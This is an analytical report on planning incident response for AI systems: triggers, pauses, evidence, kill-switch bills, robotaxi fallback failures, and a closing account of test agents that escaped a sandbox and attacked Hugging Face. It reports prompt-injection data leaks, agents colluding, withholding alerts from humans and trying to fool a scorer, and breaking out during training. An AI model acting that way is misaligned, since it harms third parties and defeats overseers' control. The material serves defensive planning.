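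Mengesha finds the same gap across frontier safety policies, which concentrate on prevention and treat each type of hazard separately. His examples include a cyber attack that disables a laboratory's biosafety controls, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous the situation is. He proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies state in advance how they would respond to scenarios chosen by an independent panel. This would make it harder for companies to choose only scenarios that suit them, but nobody has tried it yet.

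A developer can sort its list of risks by the part they share without waiting for a registry. It can then score the loss of each part by the combined consequences across every type of harm.

Failures that don't get a plan also need a record. Collman and colleagues describe how the petroleum industry counts a risk as known only if managers have formally documented it and either have a plan to reduce it or have explicitly signed off on it. An AI developer could do the same, recording who accepted the risk, why, and what change would reopen the decision.

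## Writing the response plan

The invoice company should write its plan for the data leak first, because the leak ranked first among its four failures. In this failure, hidden instructions make copies of the assistant email suppliers' bank details to a thief. Staff would have only minutes to react and wouldn't yet know the cause.

### One page for the data leak

| Part | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
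| Trigger | Six flagged emails within ten minutes, or two minutes without a signal from the email filter |
| First action | Software pauses every copy of the assistant and blocks its email account |
| Person with authority | The duty manager can widen the stop; only the finance director can end it |
| Evidence to keep | The invoices, all emails sent or blocked, each copy's log, the version of the model and its instructions |
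| Condition for restart | Staff know the cause, the new controls stop a replay of the attack, and the finance director signs |

"A suspected attack" would be a poor trigger, because two people reading the same emails could disagree about whether to suspect anything.

The first action should make sense whatever the cause, and the company should be able to undo it. Software carries it out here because a manager might take ten minutes to answer the phone. Participants in a US government workshop warned that failures of AI agents, which act through software tools, may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

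Stopping the AI should require less authority than restarting it, since a mistaken stop costs this company a few thousand dollars and a mistaken restart could cost millions. Deciding who has that authority is harder when a company buys its AI from an outside provider. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the provider or the customer's head of IT should shut the AI off. The invoice company can pause its own copies, but only the provider can withdraw the model, so the plan should list an emergency contact at the provider and state what the provider has agreed to do.

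Staff may destroy the evidence by accident, because the quickest way back to work is to delete every copy and start new ones. The fullest official advice on this is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency (CISA) published on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order told US agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

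According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the three agencies recommend keeping the model's weights, the environment it ran in, and time-stamped logs that reveal any tampering. They also want developers to record actions that the controls rejected, which can show what an agent was trying to do before it succeeded. The invoice company doesn't hold the weights, so it would have to ask its provider to keep that version of the model.

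Companies also have to keep logs long enough to investigate failures they discover late. One of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and nobody noticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the incident left by then. The same article recommends relying on logs made by the systems an agent acts on, since an agent may be able to tamper with its own. For a leak by email, that means using the email server's log.

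### False alarms against delay

A sensitive trigger catches a leak early but often stops the service for nothing. The company can find a reasonable setting by adding up the yearly cost of both:

false alarms a year × cost of each + leaks a year × minutes of delay × loss per minute

Suppose the filter flags every outgoing email that contains bank details. Some of these emails are harmless, because the assistant sometimes asks suppliers to confirm their own account numbers. Harmless emails cause one flag every 20 minutes on average, or 0.5 in ten minutes. During a leak, the filter flags one email a minute. The leak costs $100,000 a minute for half an hour, by which time the thief has everything, which gives the $3 million loss assumed earlier.

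The company counts flags in ten-minute periods, of which there are 12,000 in a working year of 2,000 hours. If the harmless flags are independent of one another, the chance that a period contains k or more of them is

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2! + … + 0.5^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

Multiplying by 12,000 gives the false alarms per year. As before, each one costs $4,000 and a leak happens once in 200 years.

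| Flags needed | False alarms a year | Their yearly cost | Loss in one leak | Leak cost per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | $84,000 | $400,000 | $2,000 | $86,000 |
| 5 | 2.1 | $8,300 | $500,000 | $2,500 | $10,800 |
| 6 | 0.17 | $700 | $600,000 | $3,000 | $3,700 |
| 7 | 0.01 | $50 | $700,000 | $3,500 | $3,550 |
| 8 | 0.0007 | $3 | $800,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Waiting for a sixth flag instead of acting on the fifth adds $100,000 to the loss in a real leak, but it cuts false alarms from two a year to one every six years. Waiting for a seventh would be slightly cheaper still. How common leaks are is a guess, but the choice barely depends on it. Six flags would be the cheapest setting if leaks were ten times more common, and seven would be if they were ten times rarer. Six is the better choice for a company that cares most about limiting a single large loss.

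The table assumes that a leak begins at the start of a ten-minute period. A rolling count would remove that assumption but cause somewhat more false alarms.

Assuming that false alarms are independent is riskier, because they can share a cause too. If the assistant asks all suppliers to confirm their details at the end of each month, that mailing alone would set off the trigger 12 times a year and cost $48,000. The company can check by counting how often each setting would have stopped the service, given last year's emails.

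Frequent stops can also weaken protection, a drawback that the table omits. The security company Check Point warns that users may start to bypass controls that interrupt work too readily, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*.

A trigger that counts flags also can't go off if the filter has crashed, so the plan treats two minutes of silence from the filter as a separate trigger. The agencies similarly call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as bad behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

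### Pausing the copies that nobody caught

Copies can share a flaw, so when the filter catches one misbehaving, others may be misbehaving too. Suppose 41 copies of the assistant are running and the filter catches one of them emailing bank details to a stranger. There is a 50% chance that this copy made an isolated error and a 50% chance that all 41 have read the hidden instructions. If the company stops only the copy it caught, an average of 20 others will keep leaking. Each minute spent investigating the cause costs about $49,000 on average, while an unnecessary stop costs $4,000. Pausing all the copies immediately is cheaper than waiting even one minute if the chance of a shared cause is above about 4%.

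The agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents, and investigating those agents for involvement or for the same failure of control. Pausing works well for the similar agents because it preserves their evidence and lets those cleared by the investigation resume where they stopped.

The inventory of shared parts shows which copies count as similar. If the hidden instructions might be the cause, the similar copies are those that could have read the same invoices. If an update might be the cause, they are all the copies that received it, including those in other departments. An executive at the security company DigiCert, quoted by IT Brew, suggests dividing agents into small local groups whose access a company can revoke together. The company can then pause a group quickly, but copies with the same flaw may be in different groups if the groups follow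 the organisation chart. Each copy therefore needs a label for every part it shares. When nobody knows the cause, the company can pause the widest group first and release copies as staff clear them.

Such a broad stop is easiest for a tester. The UK AI Security Institute, whose tests were among those that led to unauthorised actions by AI models in 2026, ended its runs on 28 July. A tester that does this loses time and data, but it has no customers waiting for the model's answers. A company whose customers depend on the model also needs milder measures.

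### Measures short of a shutdown

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted incident response to advanced AI models that are already in use. Their framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. A deployment correction is a change that a developer makes to a released model's availability or capabilities when it turns out to be dangerous. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the options as limits on users, frequency of access, capabilities or features, and particular uses, up to a complete shutdown. Developers can combine these options and can also return to an earlier version of the model.

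| Correction | In the invoice service | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Reject invoices from the senders of the suspicious batch | Everything for other suppliers |
| Limit frequency | Allow each copy five emails an hour | Most work, more slowly |
| Remove a function | Block outgoing email | Drafting payments |
| Restrict a use | Accept invoices from known suppliers only | Most payments |
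| Roll back | Return to last month's model and instructions | Everything, if the old version lacks the flaw |
| Withdraw the model | Stop the assistant altogether | Whatever staff can do by hand |

The right response depends on the cause. Rolling back is a good response to a faulty update but a poor one to hidden instructions, which may well work on the older version too. Restricting users works against one dishonest sender, but that sender may return under another name. When harm builds up slowly, an operator can start with a mild correction and strengthen it if needed. The data leak does most of its damage within half an hour, so the company should start with a full pause and then restore one function at a time.

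Check Point proposes another mild measure, called steering. Software compares each action an agent plans with the agent's original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers a safe alternative. ETN reports that in the company's own experiments, offering alternatives stopped attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished almost as many tasks as they did with no protection. These were laboratory results from a company that sells security, so operators should test steering on their own systems before relying on it. Check Point would steer an agent that is merely overzealous but immediately stop one that an outsider has hijacked. That is sensible if the operator can tell the two apart, but the invoice company probably can't at the sixth flagged email.

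A developer may also hesitate to use any correction. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two reasons: possible harm to the company and coordination problems. For example, a company that withdraws a model while its competitors keep selling theirs may lose customers without making the public much safer. Agreeing on the first action in advance means nobody has to argue for a costly stop during an emergency.

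### What agents and downloads have changed

A chatbot does no further harm once it stops answering, but an agent may still hold passwords, have scheduled tasks, or have started programs that keep running. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in the government workshop found that isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can reach many tools and connected services. The workshop report therefore discusses revoking an agent's credentials and containing everything the agent has permission to use.

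Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that telling an agent to stop also does little if the agent can still use its tools. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects it to files and accounts. The dependable way to stop it is through the harness and the accounts, which should work even if the model ignores the order. In the invoice service, the plan pauses the copies and blocks the email account, so a program that a copy had left running couldn't send anything from that account.

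Published weights are a harder problem because every correction in the table requires control over access to the model. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer can correct only the copies it runs itself. It can take the file down, ask hosting platforms to do the same, release a repaired version and warn users. But it can't delete private copies or make anyone install the repair, so people who want the dangerous version will keep it.

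A response plan for a downloadable model has to work mainly through others, such as the companies that run it and the people who defend against its misuse. The developer should write the plan before publishing the model, while it can still decide not to publish. A developer whose model weights were stolen would also have to rely mainly on others, so NIST, NSA and CISA advise paying particular attention to any channel an agent could use to copy the weights.

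Companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines can pause their copies or return to an older version without asking a provider, and they keep the model if the provider withdraws it.

### Preparing for an agent that finds the gap

The agencies' ten practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though operators may use them too. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls them the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the closed environments where developers test models. The first seven cover preparation, detection, response and recovery, and the last three cover notification.

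The practices concern what the agencies call an SI control incident. In such an incident, one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures an operator has set to limit a task or keep it under human oversight. The definition covers more than hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. It applies even if nobody outside the organisation is affected.

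"Uninstructed" excludes anything the operator or an attacker told the agent to do. The invoice company's data leak is therefore not an SI control incident, because the agent was following a thief's hidden instructions. The TechRadar article criticises this gap. The distinction is useful for studying causes afterwards, since an agent that goes beyond its task by itself needs a different fix from one that an attacker has misled. But it would be a bad trigger for the response plan, because when the alarm goes off, nobody knows who, if anyone, instructed the agent, and the bank details are leaving the company either way.

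The agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, limiting network connections to an approved list, and restricting communication between agents to intended channels. Operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They should also write a policy that matches defined scenarios to responses, and have software enforce it so that the first actions are automatic. The second practice adds severity scores, drills and a way for outsiders to report incidents. Before a training run, test or release starts, leaders should assess its risk and let it proceed only if they are satisfied with the result.

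The agencies suggest detecting failures by monitoring the model, its harness, the machine it runs on and the network. According to the TechRadar article, this list omits the accounts and digital permissions through which a working agent acts. That omission matters for the invoice company, whose monitor checks drafts but not what the assistant does with its email account.

The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate task would use. The invoice company could add an invented supplier to its records and stop the service if a single outgoing email contained that supplier's account number. This largely avoids the trade-off between false alarms and delay, but only for thefts that include the decoy.

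Monitors need protection too. If a monitor is an AI model, the agent's text might contain instructions aimed at it. The agencies recommend treating all such text as potentially hostile, blocking agents' access to the monitor and its logs, and attacking the monitor in tests before relying on it.

### From pause to restart

Investigators have to work out what happened before a restart, and a large incident may leave too many logs for people to read. A model can help, but one from the same family as the failed agent may overlook the same things. The agencies therefore recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the agent's family cross-check them. Since models from different families can still share errors, people should also read a random sample of the logs that the models labeled harmless.

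The agencies then recommend rebuilding the system from versions known to be sound and checking that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The next step is to show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

In one kind of replay, investigators feed the recorded actions, such as the exact emails that went to the thief, into the new controls. This shows clearly whether the controls block those emails, but a filter that blocks them may miss the same details in a different format, so the test should include variations.

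Investigators can also replay the incident by giving the agent the same task again. The result is harder to interpret because AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions, which workshop participants named as an obstacle to reproducing incidents. Suppose the hidden instructions work on 2% of attempts. A single replay would show no failure 98% of the time even if nobody had repaired anything. By the rule of three, investigators need about 150 clean replays in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 2%. Even those replays are weak evidence if the agent recognises them as tests.

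Incidents during training need extra care because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If an agent broke out of its environment and found the answers to its task, it may have received a high score, and resuming the training could then teach the model to break out more often. Penalising only the break-outs that the monitor noticed might instead teach it to break out less visibly. The agencies call for "training-safe recovery", which avoids both outcomes. A developer could return to a copy of the weights saved before the incident, remove the affected runs from the training data and block the agent's way out before continuing. If the model had been learning the habit gradually, the saved copy may already have it, so the developer should test several earlier copies.

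The people in charge should record why they decided to restart and what risk they accepted. The invoice company could restart five of its 41 copies first. Giving those five the same mix of invoices as before can reveal a remaining shared flaw while putting less data at risk than restarting all 41.

### The dispute over kill switches

All these plans assume that operators keep the ability to stop their systems and are willing to use it. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives to make both compulsory. The bill covers companies that operate a model whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

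Those companies would have to be able to refuse new requests, block users, reduce computing power, disable individual abilities or shut the model down, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures if, for example, a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitors, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out itself and keep the weights and records. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day.

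Supporters argue that AI now takes actions instead of only answering questions, and that the government needs clear authority before an emergency. A company may also hesitate to stop a product that earns it hundreds of millions of dollars, and a government order would require it to stop. The government could also coordinate the response by ordering several companies to act at once.

Critics doubt that the power would work in time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. The bill requires each company to be able to stop its own systems and creates no central switch, so the objection of another expert, quoted by IT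 Brew, who compared a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally, does not apply to it.

Thierer's point about speed is stronger. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), while the invoice company's leak would be over in 30 minutes. An order could still help if a danger lasts for weeks or a company refuses to act. For fast failures, the valuable part of the bill is the requirement that companies maintain the controls, which they could use themselves within minutes.

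The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. It therefore probably would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed the attack two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

Another bipartisan bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A Senate bill announced in September would require an "emergency button". In Britain, an amendment similar to the American kill-switch proposal failed.

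In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Passage before the session ended was the goal of Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

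The most important objection for users is that a sudden shutdown can itself cause many failures at once. If the government ordered the invoice company's provider to withdraw its model, the assistant and the monitor would stop together, along with every other customer's services that depended on that model. A few late invoices would do little harm, but a hospital that used the model to check prescriptions could have serious problems within an hour. The bill partly allows for this by letting an order begin with a milder measure, and the government could require a developer to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The developer can do that only if the replacement is ready and doesn't have the fault that led to the order.

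## Keeping a fallback that does not fail at the same moment

A fallback helps little if the event that stops the AI system also disables the fallback, or if every copy of the system needs it at once. Testing one copy will usually miss both problems. Robotaxis provide well-documented examples because they fail on public streets.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In uncertain cases, a car can request confirmation from a remote assistant that it may go, and it waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks in its early days as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

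The timeline below draws on Waymo's (2026) answers to the California Public Utilities Commission and on city records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The mayor's message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars cope without notable trouble |
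| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo's own facilities lose power, and it starts recalling cars |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual volume |
| 5:28 pm | Emergency staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
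| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars operating in the blackout area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, some of which had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

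People had to move the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covers a city hearing in March, reports that by Waymo's count, the company's crews or tow trucks moved 62 cars and first responders moved two. City records show that first responders moved at least four. KQED also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

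By the time of the hearing, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED. The number on duty during the blackout is not public. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo declined at the hearing to give its ratio of operators to cars.

### How a queue outgrows its helpers

A simple queue with invented rates shows how a system can cope with small outages but fail in a large one. There are 2,500 cars that each request help once an hour, or about 42 requests a minute in total. Seventy helpers each clear one request a minute, so they are busy about 60% of the time.

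Then a blackout hits 800 of the cars, and each of those asks every five minutes. The other 1,700 ask as often as before, so the helpers receive

800/5 + 1,700/60 ≈ 188 requests a minute.

They can clear only 70 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by about 118 a minute. After ten minutes, about 1,180 requests are waiting, which is about 17 minutes of work.

| Cars in the blackout | Requests per minute | With 70 helpers |
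|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 28 a minute to spare |
| 150 | 69 | Barely keep up |
| 200 | 78 | Fall behind by 8 a minute |
| 800 | 188 | Fall behind by 118 a minute |

An operator that had only been through outages affecting 150 cars would have seen no serious delay and might think the system safe.

The calculation assumes that cars keep sending new requests while they wait. If each car instead sends one request and stands still until someone answers, the queue levels off at about 850 cars, each waiting about 12 minutes. Some 570 of them would be in the blackout, and the other 280 or so would be where the lights still worked. Sharing one pool of helpers is efficient on ordinary days, but it spreads the delay from an emergency to the whole fleet.

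### Sizing the fallback

The first design rule is to size the fallback for the number of units that could need it at the same time, not for average demand. In the example, that means nearly three times as many helpers. An operator can also reduce the number of requests.

| Change | Requests per minute | Helpers | Do they keep up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the helpers | 188 | 140 | No |
| Nearly triple the helpers | 188 | 200 | Yes |
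| Half the blackout cars park themselves | 108 | 70 | No |
| Blackout cars ask every 30 minutes | 55 | 70 | Yes |

With 200 helpers, about four in five would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo told the hearing that it can add remote staff as demand rises, but if they need half an hour to start work, a long queue will already have formed.

Reducing requests is cheaper, provided the operator quickly recognises that the requests share a cause. If it tells the cars in the blackout to ask only every 30 minutes, the helpers can handle 15 more requests a minute than they receive. By the simple count, they then need 16 minutes to clear the backlog from a two-minute surge and 79 minutes for a ten-minute one. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after the surge. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management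 failure" in Fortune (2025) and said that Waymo should have stopped earlier.

But fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. If all the cars misjudge the same kind of junction, nobody may notice until one of them crashes. As a compromise, a helper could confirm once that a signal is dark and send that answer to every car nearby. Each car would still have to check for itself whether the road is clear, because that changes from second to second.

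### A safe action that needs no help

Extra helpers can't assist a car that has lost its connection to them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage also knocked out cellular networks. In its accounts, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention the networks, so it is unclear how much lost connections contributed. Planners should still assume that one power cut can both create the need for help and break the connection to the helpers.

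Each unit therefore needs a safe action it can take alone. Stopping in the lane is a poor choice for a fleet because it blocks other traffic, including the crews who come to move the cars. Pulling over and parking is better, and Waymo told its cars to do this after it suspended service. It then brought them back to its depots in waves. Suspending service does not immediately clear the streets, because cars still have to reach a parking space or depot, perhaps through more junctions with dark traffic lights.

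### A line for the emergency services

A fleet operator's emergency line needs its own staff. The city's 911 operators received 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than average, so they had little time to wait on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its response to hotline calls.

Protecting the line would have taken few staff. The 31 calls came over about five hours, or one every ten minutes on average. At three minutes each, they would have taken about an hour and a half in total. Two or three people with no other duties could probably have answered nearly all of them immediately, even if several came in together.

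Whoever answers the line needs authority over tow trucks and field crews to get a stalled car moved. The ambulance crew's colleagues first called at 5:28 pm, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a Waymo team would arrive. San Francisco's fire department also says that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so a firefighter on the spot needs a quick way to take control of it.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

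Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces their requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo has trained its hotline staff further and now sorts problems by priority. Sorting helps even when the queue is too long. If 5% of the 188 requests a minute in the example are urgent, the helpers can answer those nine or so first while the rest wait. KQED reports that Waymo also improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added.

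A California law, AB 1777, gave operators until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The city wants state regulators to also require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet and are updated as it grows. Waymo told the commission in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current proceeding needed to address. The city has the better argument, because the checks that overloaded Waymo's helpers dated from when its fleet was smaller.

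### The strandings of 4 July 2026

Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again after the Independence Day fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stuck cars, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports around a dozen. Crowds and the closure of the Golden Gate Bridge had jammed the roads, and many people lost phone service. Some cars stood so long that their batteries ran down, and tow trucks had to remove them.

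SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of robotaxis that waited behind one disabled car instead of driving round it, making the blockage larger. Human drivers further back slowly realised that the robotaxis weren't moving and overtook them one by one.

Congestion triggered these strandings, not dark signals, so they don't show whether the blackout repairs work. There is also no evidence that the remote staff ran out of capacity that night. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once, but he was speaking generally. The strandings do show that the changes since December had not given the fleet a dependable way to clear the road in every kind of emergency, since a blackout marker doesn't help a car with an empty battery in a traffic jam.

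### The halt in Wuhan

Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan in March 2026 in a similar fleet-wide failure. Police began receiving reports at about 8:57 pm, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). If the unconfirmed account of a lost cloud connection is right, more remote staff would not have helped. The emergency services became the fallback when stranded passengers called the police, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

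Chinese regulators responded more forcefully than California's. They suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require cars to use their own systems to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote help, according to 凤凰网科技. This is the right requirement for a lost connection, but an operator would have to show that the cars' response is still safe when hundreds of them respond at the same time. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mostly on simpler suburban roads, FintecDaily reports.

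### When the helper is a reviewer

Companies that use AI agents often have a person review the cases an agent flags as uncertain. These reviewers can face the same surge as Waymo's helpers. Suppose a bank changes the format of its account numbers, and the invoice company's 41 copies each start sending the clerk 12 flagged drafts an hour. The clerk would then receive 492 drafts an hour but can properly check only 20.

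A waiting robotaxi is easy to see, but a backlog of payment drafts is hard to notice when a clerk approves them in batches, as in the month-end rush. At 492 drafts an hour, the clerk has about seven seconds for each. The queue stays short and the log shows a human approval for every payment, so the safeguard seems to be working when it has stopped. The company should therefore limit how many drafts a clerk can approve in an hour and hold any that nobody has reviewed. Holding an invoice due next month is safe, but holding an urgent hospital alert would be dangerous, so such alerts need enough staff or a different rule.

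The company can also group the drafts by the reason the assistant gave. The clerk then answers one question about the new format instead of 492 questions about payments. A wrong answer would affect all 492, so a second person should check it, and the company should release a few payments before the rest.

If the AI provider has an outage, the clerk has to draft payments by hand and needs to know which ones can wait. If the assistant handles 1,000 invoices a day but only 80 are due before the service is likely to return, a clerk who processes 20 an hour can finish those 80 in four hours. A fallback that could handle all 1,000 would cost far more and add little.

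### When everyone has the same second provider

A company's fallback AI provider may also be the fallback for many of its first provider's other customers. Suppose provider A normally answers 600 requests a second, and provider B answers 300 but has capacity for 360. If A fails and all its customers switch, B receives 900 requests a second and can answer only 40% of them. If B treats all requests equally, its own customers lose most of their service too, although nothing was wrong with B. Software that automatically resends failed requests adds to the load.

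A customer of A that tested switching to B on an ordinary day would have found that it worked. A better check is to ask B how much capacity it guarantees and whether it has promised the same capacity to others. In this example, B can spare 60 requests a second, a tenth of A's traffic. That is enough if A's customers send only the most important tenth of their requests, but a customer that sends everything would use capacity the others need, so B has to enforce a limit for each customer.

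A company that can't rely on a share of B's capacity needs a fallback that other customers can't use up, such as staff who can do the urgent work by hand or a smaller model on its own machines. The company needs to test the smaller model on the urgent tasks and have enough computing power to handle all of them at once. The model also has to run without the first provider's login system, because an outage there could lock the company out of its fallback.

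## The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

The AI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face shared what they found and worked together, unlike the stranded cars in San Francisco and Wuhan, which each followed their own rules. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and intended each agent to work alone and offline. But hundreds of them exchanged messages, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which was not part of the test.

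OpenAI and METR published the two main accounts on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's is a technical report with a shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helped write. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's researcher on the project, has summarised METR's report. METR and Redwood therefore give a single outside view, based on data that OpenAI supplied.

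### How the agents got out

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The agents ran in closed environments without internet access. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package server, which could fetch files from the internet.

| Date (2026) | Event |
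|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents on the package server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitor raises an alarm, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the server and shuts it down |
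| 7 July | OpenAI resumes testing with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in public data and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19 July | Another alarm sounds at OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the tests |
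| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, the agents went from having access to one part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Dubach, a blogger who went through Hugging Face's timeline, counts 17,613 recorded actions.

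### How many took part

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The attackers were 58% of the agents on the board, but 3.5% of all the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part.

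An agent's chance of joining therefore depended heavily on whether it had met the others. Some of the difference may come from selection, since agents already looking for a way to cheat were more likely to find the board. Even so, anyone who used the 3.5% to predict what the agents would do once in contact would be badly wrong.

The messages contained credentials, hacking tools, requests for help and work assignments. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Agents that were running out of time carried out experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results could help the other agents. METR thinks the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

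Some copies read the board and declined to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. But when METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person, it found between three and six, and none of them went on to do so. Any safeguard that relied on copies to report one another would have failed here.

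### What moved them

Greenblatt notes that within four hours, the agents could work out the flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, which led them to expect that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool that scorer.

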